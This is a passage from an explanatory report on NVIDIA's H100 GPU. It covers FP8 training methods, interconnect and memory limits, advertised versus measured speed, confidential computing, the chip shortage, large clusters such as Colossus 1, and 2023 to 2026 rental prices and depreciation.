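3. It multiplies every value by the scale and rounds to the nearest E4M3 number. A value of 0.003 becomes 67.2, which rounds to 64.
4. The tensor core multiplies the result by numbers from a second tensor, which has its own scale. If the largest weight is 0.5, the scale for the weights is 896, and a weight of 0.25 becomes 224. The product is 64 × 224 = 14,336.
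5. The tensor core adds up the products in a longer format.
6. The chip divides the finished sum by both scales and stores it in 16 or 32 bits. Here the single product becomes 0.000714. The exact answer is 0.00075.

The error in this product is about 5%. Rounding to E4M3 can shift a value by up to 6%, but the errors go in both directions and partly cancel over thousands of products. Without the scale, 0.003 would have become 0.0039, 30% too high.

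Finding the largest value requires an extra pass through memory. NVIDIA's *FP8 Delayed Scaling* describes a variant that avoids the extra pass by using the largest value from recent steps, by default the last 1,024. If a new value is too large for the resulting scale, the software clips it to the format's maximum.

At launch, NVIDIA described an engine that chooses between 8 and 16 bits for each layer by analyzing the layer's output. The library's documentation describes a less automatic process, in which the programmer picks a recipe and the software computes the scales. By default, the recipe uses E4M3 in the forward pass and E5M2 in the backward pass.

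Because the whole tensor shares one scale, a single unusually large value, or outlier, can make small values inaccurate. If one value in the example were 20 instead of 0.02, the scale would fall from 22,400 to 22.4. A value of 0.0001, which E4M3 previously stored with an error of 0.4%, would then be off by 13%, and 0.00004 would become zero. E4M3 keeps its full precision down to about 1/29,000 of the largest value, so only values smaller than that are affected.

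Micikevicius and colleagues tested the formats on language models with up to 175 billion weights. Three quarters of the way through training the largest model, perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was 6.68 with FP8 and 6.65 with BF16. But these tests simulated FP8 by rounding the inputs to 8-bit values and then doing the arithmetic in 16-bit formats, so they could not reveal problems in how a real chip adds up 8-bit products.

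### FP8 in real training runs

Developers were slow to adopt FP8 for their largest models. In 2024, Meta released Llama 3 405B, which it had trained in BF16 even though its H100s offered twice the peak speed in FP8. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), no large open model used FP8 for training before DeepSeek-V3, which came out in December 2024.

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token. Its developers trained it on 2,048 H800s, the export version of the H100, which has slower NVLink. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training that mixes FP8 with higher-precision formats. The three large matrix multiplications in each linear layer, one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, take FP8 inputs. Attention, normalization, the first and last layers, and the part that chooses which weights to use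 for each token stay in BF16 or FP32. Master weights and accumulated gradients are in FP32.

DeepSeek changed NVIDIA's standard method in two ways. First, it limited the damage from outliers by giving each run of 128 activations and each 128 × 128 block of weights its own scale, instead of using one scale per tensor. An outlier then affects only its own group. The smaller groups also need less range, so DeepSeek could use the more precise E4M3 for gradients too. The grouping matters. When DeepSeek scaled gradients in 128 × 128 blocks, a 16-billion-weight test model failed after about 300 billion tokens.

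The second change compensates for the limited precision of Hopper's tensor cores, which keep only about 14 bits of the running total when the inputs are FP8, compared with FP32's 24 significant bits. Once the total reaches 1, adding a product smaller than about 0.0001 leaves it unchanged. In DeepSeek's test with sums of 4,096 products, the largest error was nearly 2%. DeepSeek's program therefore moves the partial sum to the ordinary cores after every 128 products. These cores apply the scales and add the result to a total in full FP32, while another group of threads keeps the tensor cores working.

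With both changes, the training loss stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 loss in two test runs of roughly a trillion tokens each, one on a model with 16 billion weights and one on a model with about 230 billion. DeepSeek did not train the full model a second time in BF16, so these smaller runs are the best evidence that FP8 did not make it worse.

The main training run covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.664 million GPU-hours. Later stages brought the total to 2.788 million. DeepSeek's widely quoted cost of $5.6 million assumes a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour and leaves out earlier research and test runs.

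By the rule of 6 FLOP, the main run took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about ten times as much as GPT-3. It used 304 H800-years, compared with 405 V100-years for GPT-3. Each H800 averaged about 340 TFLOPS, only 17% of its FP8 peak. Part of the reason is that this kind of model creates traffic between GPUs, and DeepSeek set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processor groups to handle it.

*To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) takes DeepSeek's custom software as evidence that earlier FP8 methods were not stable enough to save money. The slow adoption of FP8 fits that view, but later results support giving smaller groups of values their own scales. *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8* (2025) tested a format with a separate scale for every 32 values, simulated on H100-generation chips. An 8-billion-weight model trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took more than twice as many FLOP as GPT-3, and its perplexity stayed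 within 0.5% of the BF16 result. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, supports MXFP8 in hardware. In *FP8-Flow-MoE* (2025), a 16-billion-weight model trained in FP8 on Hopper chips for 200 billion tokens with almost the same loss as in BF16. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, found no measurable loss of quality from FP8 weights.

The speed gains are smaller than the doubled peak suggests, because scaling and converting the numbers takes time and some operations stay in 16 bits. In tests of single layers on an H100, *TorchAO* (2025) measured speeds from 0.74 times that of BF16 for small matrices to 1.47 times for large ones. *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* (2025) cut total training time by 7% to 22%. The gain was larger in a benchmark based on GPT-3, for which SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200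 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (2025) reports 534 TFLOPS per GPU in BF16 and 782 in FP8 at the end of 2024, an increase of 46%. These figures are 54% of the BF16 peak and 39.5% of the FP8 peak.

Developers are moving to 4-bit formats, which Blackwell supports and the H100's tensor cores do not. *Quartet II* (2026) trained models on Blackwell chips 1.48 to 1.68 times as fast as in BF16, with the largest gain on the largest model. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) reached twice the BF16 speed.

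### Keeping the tensor cores supplied

Each of the H100's 132 processor groups has up to 228 KB of fast memory for the tiles its tensor cores are multiplying. Two FP16 tiles of 128 × 128 numbers take up 64 KB. The group's four tensor cores multiply them in 0.56 microseconds, so the next pair has to be ready by then.

On the A100, a program's threads had to calculate the address of each piece of data and manage the copying. The H100 has a separate circuit for this, the Tensor Memory Accelerator. One thread gives it the size and position of a block, and it copies the whole block while the tensor cores work on the previous one. The circuit also counts the bytes that arrive, so waiting threads can sleep until the block is complete.

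This hides delays but doesn't add bandwidth. If all 132 groups fetched new tiles from main memory at that pace, they would need about 15 TB/s, more than four times what the memory delivers. Groups therefore have to reuse tiles and share them through the chip's 50 MB cache. On the H100, neighbouring groups can also read each other's fast memory directly.

The links between GPUs also sped up less than arithmetic did. The H100 has 18 NVLink links where the A100 has 12, which raises the speed from 300 to 450 GB/s in each direction. For the GPT-3 layer split across eight GPUs, the time for arithmetic at peak speed falls from 8.9 to 2.8 ms, but the time for exchanging data falls only from 1.2 to 0.8 ms. The exchanges add 28% to the arithmetic time on the H100, compared with 13% on the A100.

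NVIDIA reduced the amount of data each GPU sends by having the new NVSwitch chips add up the contributions from all eight GPUs. In a ring of eight, each GPU sends 1.75 times the size of its data. With the new switches, each GPU sends its data roughly once and receives the total. At full link speed, this cuts the exchange time to about 0.45 ms, or 16% of the arithmetic time.

### Advertised and measured speed

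NVIDIA also advertised up to 9 times faster training and up to 30 times faster inference (running a finished model) than the A100. Both figures were projections, and their assumptions are in the small print of a September 2022 NVIDIA data sheet.

The ninefold claim came from comparing two clusters of 8,000 GPUs training a model with 395 billion weights. Like DeepSeek-V3, the model uses only some of its weights for each token, and such models send a lot of data between servers. The A100s used an ordinary server network, while the H100s used a new system that extended NVLink to as many as 256 GPUs, so much of the gain would have come from the network. The new system was not yet on sale when NVIDIA announced the H100.

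The thirtyfold claim was for a chatbot with 530 billion weights that had to answer within one second. Within that limit, 32 A100s could handle 4 requests at a time, while 16 H100s could handle 60, or 30 times as many per chip. With limits of 1.5 or 2 seconds, the projected advantage fell to between 16 and 20 times.

Measured gains were smaller. MLPerf is a set of standard speed tests run by an industry consortium. In its inference tests, the H100 was up to 4.5 times as fast as the A100, Salvator reported for NVIDIA in *NVIDIA Hopper Sweeps AI Inference Benchmarks in MLPerf Debut*. The industry analyst Gwennap noted in *Hopper, Startups Debut MLPerf Scores* that the results fell short of NVIDIA's expectations.

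NVIDIA first announced that the H100 trained models up to 6.7 times as fast as the A100, but it used the A100's oldest results. Better software had since made the A100 2.5 times as fast. In 2023, NVIDIA made a fairer comparison, with recent A100 results, and reported that the H100 was up to 3.1 times as fast. That is almost exactly the ratio of the two chips' peak 16-bit speeds, although some of the H100 tests used FP8.

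Training GPT-3 requires 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, which would take one H100 about 10 years at its BF16 peak of 989 TFLOPS, or 5 years at its FP8 peak. At the utilisation SemiAnalysis gives, it would take 18.6 years in BF16 and 12.7 in FP8. The projection for one A100 was 95 years, so the H100 is about five times as fast in BF16. Its higher peak accounts for a factor of 3.2, and higher utilisation for the remaining factor of 1.6. Much of the gain in utilisation is probably due to three more years of software development.

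MLPerf's GPT-3 test gives a similar figure. In 2023, 512 H100s using some FP8 finished it in 64.3 minutes. The test covers one billion tokens, according to NVIDIA's *Acing the Test*, so all 300 billion would take about 19 H100-years at the same speed. These benchmarks are short, and a real run would lose more time to crashes and restarts.

### The H200

The H200 has the same processor as the H100, so its peak speeds are the same and the GPT-3 calculation still gives 10 years. It has 141 GB of memory instead of 80 GB, and its memory bandwidth is 4.8 TB/s instead of 3.35 TB/s.

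The difference matters more for running models. To generate a token for a single user, the chip has to read every weight from memory. A model with 70 billion weights in FP8 takes 70 GB, so an H100 can generate at most 48 tokens per second and an H200 about 69. The H200 also has 71 GB left for other users' conversations, compared with 10 GB on the H100.

### Confidential computing

Normally, whoever controls a server can read the data its GPUs process. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this, and NVIDIA describes the H100 as the first AI accelerator to support it. The customer's program runs in a protected area of the server's main processor. The H100 extends that protection by blocking outside access to its own memory, and both processors encrypt the data they send each other. An AI company can then rent GPUs without revealing its model's weights to the cloud provider.

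The customer also needs evidence that the chip is genuine and that the protection is on, which attestation provides. Each H100 contains a unique secret key. The customer sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns a report containing that number and digital fingerprints of its firmware and settings, signed with its key. The customer checks the signature against NVIDIA's certificates and compares the fingerprints with the published values. The random number shows that the report is not a copy of an old one.

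AI governance researchers have proposed using the same attestation method to check compliance with rules or treaties on AI. A data center could prove to a regulator or a rival country that its chips run an agreed program, for example one that records how much computing power each training run uses. Inspectors would not need to see the model or its data, which companies and governments are unlikely to hand over. Attestation alone cannot show what a computation is for or reveal undeclared chips, and attackers with physical access to the hardware have broken similar protections.

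## The H100 in the training race: shortage, clusters and prices (2023 to 2026)

NVIDIA began selling the H100 in the autumn of 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. By the next summer, companies that wanted to build or run similar chatbots were asking for more H100s than NVIDIA could deliver. *Nvidia H100 GPUs* (Pascal, 2023), which drew on conversations with cloud executives and startup founders, reported that Microsoft's and Google's clouds had effectively run out of H100s for customers who wanted hundreds or thousands, and that Amazon's was close. A startup that ordered 5,000 could expect the first few thousand in four to five months and the rest in about six. A server with eight H100s cost $300,000 to $380,000.

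### The packaging bottleneck

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes NVIDIA's chips, could produce enough processors but fell behind on CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), the later step that joins each processor to its memory. Each stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) exchanges data over 1,024 lines, and the H100 uses five stacks, so the package needs more than 5,000 data lines. An ordinary circuit board can't fit that many lines in so small a space. TSMC therefore places the processor and the stacks side by side on a slice of silicon with much finer wiring, then mounts that slice on the base that connects to the server.

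In September 2023 TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said the company could meet about 80% of its customers' needs and expected the shortage of CoWoS packaging capacity to last another year and a half (Shilov, 2023, *TSMC*). Other packaging companies offered similar services but had little reason to expand, because a mistake on a package like the H100's ruins the processor and all its memory instead of a single chip. TSMC planned to double its own capacity in 2024.

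HBM was scarce too, because it is very hard to manufacture. Pascal believed that NVIDIA bought all or most of the H100's memory from SK Hynix of South Korea.

### Who wanted H100s, and who got them

Pascal also guessed how many H100s each company might want:

| Buyer | H100s wanted, August 2023 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50,000 |
| Meta | 25,000, or 100,000 and more |
| Inflection, an AI startup | 22,000 |
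| Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle, for their clouds | 30,000 each |
| CoreWeave, Lambda and other small clouds | 100,000 together |
| The AI developers Anthropic, Character, Helsing and Mistral | 10,000 each |

Pascal's total of 432,000 uses the higher figure for Meta and includes some chips twice, because OpenAI rented its GPUs from Microsoft. At about $35,000 each, 432,000 chips would cost $15 billion, three and a half times what NVIDIA's data center business took in from February to April 2023.

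NVIDIA gave each customer an allocation rather than simply selling to the highest bidder. A cloud company could get extra chips by naming an end user that NVIDIA liked, such as a well-known startup. Large orders with money up front also helped. Pascal's contacts suspected that NVIDIA held back from clouds that designed competing chips. The order figures fit this suspicion but don't prove it. CoreWeave, a young company in which NVIDIA had invested, had booked 35,000 to 40,000 H100s, while Google's cloud had about 25,000.

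Some buyers ordered chips before they needed them because they feared getting none later. This inflated demand in 2023 and makes TSMC's 80% hard to interpret, because that figure is a share of what customers asked for. Still, later purchases suggest that Pascal's total was not too high. In January 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would have about 350,000 H100s by the end of that year. Elon Musk's xAI, which is missing from the list, installed 100,000 by September. Hoarding probably affected the timing of orders more than the number of chips companies eventually wanted.

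### Meta's cluster for Llama 3

Meta trained Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 H100s, part of a cluster of about 24,000. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the layout. Two servers of eight GPUs share a rack, 192 racks form a pod of 3,072 GPUs, and eight pods make up the cluster. Inside a pod, all GPUs can use their full network speed of 50 GB/s each at the same time. Between pods, the network has a seventh of that capacity.

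Meta combined tensor, pipeline and data parallelism, as Narayanan and colleagues had done with A100s. Each pipeline of sixteen servers held one copy of the model, and 128 copies ran at once during the main stage of training. Meta sent the traffic between copies over the longest and slowest routes, because that traffic can overlap with calculation.

Each GPU averaged 400 TFLOPS, about 40% of its 16-bit peak, compared with 430 TFLOPS when Meta used half as many GPUs. Meta kept the number of tokens per step constant, so doubling the number of copies of the model left each copy with fewer sequences to fill its pipeline. A late stage of training, on sequences of 131,072 tokens, ran at 380 TFLOPS per GPU.

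The whole run had a compute budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 120 times what was used to train GPT-3. At 400 TFLOPS per GPU, 16,384 H100s would take 67 days to complete it without interruptions. At the same rate, they could repeat GPT-3's training in 13 hours.

During 54 days of training, Meta recorded 466 interruptions, of which 47 were planned. The other 419 were unplanned and occurred about once every three hours.

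| Cause of unplanned interruption | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35% |
| GPU's high-bandwidth memory | 72 | 17% |
| Software bug | 54 | 13% |
| Network switch or cable | 35 | 8% |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 | 8% |
| Other | 78 | 19% |

(Meta's paper gives 30.1% for faulty GPUs, but 148 of 419 is 35%. The same slip lowers its figure for all GPU problems to 58.7%, when its own counts add up to 64%.)

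One failure can stop the entire job, because all the GPUs have to finish a step before any of them can begin the next. Meta's software regularly saved the model's state and restarted from the last save. It handled all but three interruptions without much human help, and the cluster spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. Midday heat slowed the GPUs by 1% to 2%, and when all of them paused together, the data center's power use could change suddenly by tens of megawatts.

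With 100,000 GPUs and the same failure rate per chip, an interruption would come every half hour.

### Colossus 1

xAI, now part of Musk's SpaceX, built a cluster of that size in Memphis, Tennessee. The research group Epoch AI has reconstructed its history from satellite images, permits and company statements. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, work on a former Electrolux building began on 24 April 2024, and 100,000 H100s were in place by 2 September, 131 days later. The computing equipment needed 139 MW, or about 1.4 kW per GPU, twice the chip's own maximum.

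By February 2025 the site had 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s. In July xAI added 30,000 Blackwell B200s, which brought the site's power to 340 MW and its estimated cost to $12.9 billion.

In May 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that SpaceX had struggled to use the site for its own models. SpaceX's engineers ran into delays linking Colossus 1 with two other campuses more than ten miles away. Light in a glass fiber takes about 80 microseconds to cover ten miles, while messages across Meta's cluster took at most tens of microseconds. The network equipment in Memphis was also ageing, and the mix of chip generations caused problems.

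According to Epoch AI, a B200 does 2.5 times as many calculations per second as an H100. If engineers split a training run evenly across all 230,000 chips, each B200 finishes its share early and sits idle until the H100s finish, which cuts the site's total speed by about a sixth. Giving the B200s more work avoids this loss but makes the software more complicated. SpaceX's newer sites use only Blackwell chips.

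Anthropic's rent to SpaceX was initially $1.25 billion a month. 凤凰网科技's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026) reports that this covered about 325,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 and its successor, Colossus II, which works out to $5.30 per GPU per hour. After several additions, the contracts run to 2029 and could cost Anthropic up to $120.5 billion, but either company can end them much sooner. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *Anthropic and SpaceX* that either can give 90 days' notice from January 2027 on one contract and from March on the other.

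### A month of work for 100,000 H100s

At 40% utilisation, close to what Meta achieved, 100,000 H100s perform

100,000 GPUs × 989 trillion FLOP per second × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. If they lose a tenth of the time to interruptions, as Meta's cluster nearly did, it takes 32 days. Meta's 16,384 GPUs would need about six months.

In September 2024, xAI already had enough H100s to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. Most Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed this in December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), along with a proposal for slowing AI development when safety work falls behind. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) says this compute figure includes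 the later stages of training. A commenter there pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may still exceed 10²⁶ FLOP.

AI companies use chips for more than training the models they release. They also run experiments, train models they never release, and answer users' requests, so the low figure doesn't mean that they have more chips than they need. As early as 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that if forced to choose, the company would rather have more capacity for running models than for training them.

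A cluster's size is a poor guide to how good its owner's models are. Training computation also matters for regulation, because some rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said a limit of 10²⁶ floating-point operations would miss some capable models and recommended 10²⁵, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s reach 10²⁵ in three days.

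### Other chips, and the H100 as a unit

Meta, xAI and DeepSeek relied heavily on the H100 and its variants, but Google trained its Gemini models on its own TPUs, and Anthropic used TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips alongside NVIDIA's. The shortage of packaging came closer to affecting every leading developer. Shilov notes that Google's and Amazon's chips also used HBM and TSMC's CoWoS process, so a company could not avoid the shortage just by designing its own processor.

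The H100 became the unit in which people compare stocks of AI chips. Epoch AI calculates a site's H100-equivalents by dividing its total 8-bit speed by that of one H100, 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. An A100 counts as about 0.32 H100-equivalents, and Colossus 1, which has 230,000 GPUs, counts as 276,000.

The H100-equivalent measures peak arithmetic and leaves out memory, so an H200 counts as one H100. An H20 counts as only 0.15, yet it can generate text for a single user about 20% faster than an H100. The unit also leaves out the links between chips, so an H800 counts as a full H100. The total is the same whether the chips are in one building with a good network or in ten buildings without one. H100-equivalents are useful for rough totals, but they can't show how large a model a company could train.

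### Rental prices

Many AI companies rent GPUs by the hour. In 2023, Oracle quoted one of Pascal's contacts close to $4 an hour for an 80 GB A100, nearly twice Google's price. At the end of 2024, DeepSeek assumed $2 an hour for the much faster H800. Computing had become much cheaper, though a quote and an accounting assumption can't establish the exact rate of decline.

In 2026 the H100 became scarce again as companies that could not get enough Blackwell chips, or the Rubin chips that followed, turned to older ones. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that the H100 rental price rose 22% in a month on an index published by Ornn, a trading platform for computing power. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives two other measures for October, one based on completed rentals at "neoclouds" (newer companies, such as CoreWeave,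 that specialize in GPUs) and the other on advertised prices.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | H100 price per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Early August | Ornn index | $2.69 |
| 7 September | Ornn index | $3.28 |
| 16 October | Completed neocloud rentals | $2.74 |
| 12 to 18 October | Median advertised price | $3.53 |

These figures come from different sources, so they do not form a single series. The neocloud index's price for 16 October is 16% lower than Ornn's for 7 September, but the neocloud index had risen by 4.6% over the previous 30 days. It must therefore have been about $2.62 in mid-September, well below Ornn's figure from nine days earlier. Prices also change quickly. In the month to 7 September, Ornn's ranged from about $2.50 to more than $3.

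H100 and H200 prices rose again in the last week of November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). There were also signs of weaker demand. SpaceX cut its prices for small Blackwell clusters by 20% to 35%, and Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, according to a SemiAnalysis report cited in 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. Epoch AI counts 50,000 H200s at Colossus 1, so those are probably the chips Anthropic leased.

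### How fast an H100 loses its value

Companies depreciate a GPU by spreading its cost over the years they expect to use it. Suppose an H100 and its share of the server cost $45,000. The annual expense is $7,500 over six years, the usual period for large cloud companies, or $15,000 over three. Choosing six years instead of three raises reported profit by $7,500 per GPU in each of the first three years and lowers it by the same amount in each of the next three.

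In 2025 the investor Michael Burry argued that big technology companies were depreciating AI chips over too many years and so overstating their profits. If three years were the right period, an H100 from late 2022 would have been worth almost nothing by late 2025. Yet an H100 rented around the clock at $2.74 an hour brings in $24,000 a year. Its electricity costs roughly 14 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, so a four-year-old H100 would be well worth running even with half its hours unsold.

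Older chips have lasted too. *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* (Tom's Hardware) reports that CoreWeave has signed contracts for A100s that run into 2029, nine years after the chip came out. The chips don't wear out quickly either. Meta recorded about nine GPU and memory problems per hundred H100s per year, which people often mistake for a failure rate. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) explains that Meta counted interrupted jobs, and that a restart fixes most memory errors. A university cluster with 608 H100s had an annual replacement rate of 0.82%, based on only two replaced cards in 146 days.

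This evidence counts against a three-year life for the H100, but it doesn't show that spreading the chip's cost equally over six years is right. Zeoli argues that a GPU earns most of its money early, when it has few faster competitors. If so, equal yearly charges overstate profit in the early years and understate it in the later ones, even if the chip lasts six years.

High H100 rents in 2026 also depend on the shortage of newer chips. Where electricity is the limit, owners already have a reason to replace H100s, because a B200 earned about $3.30 an hour per kilowatt and an H100 about $2.40, at Ornn's September prices and Epoch AI's power figures. If Blackwell and Rubin chips become plentiful, H100 rents could fall quickly. In *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, Ornn predicts that demand will hold up because companies can run free, downloadable models cheaply on older GPUs, though Ornn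 has an interest in an active rental market.

The indexes also don't show how many chips are idle or what large customers pay under private contracts. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) argue in *The Second Contract* that the real test comes when a chip's first long contract ends and its owner has to find a new customer. The H200s that Anthropic is giving up are an early case. SpaceX is offering them for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market price in late November but slightly above Ornn's price in September.
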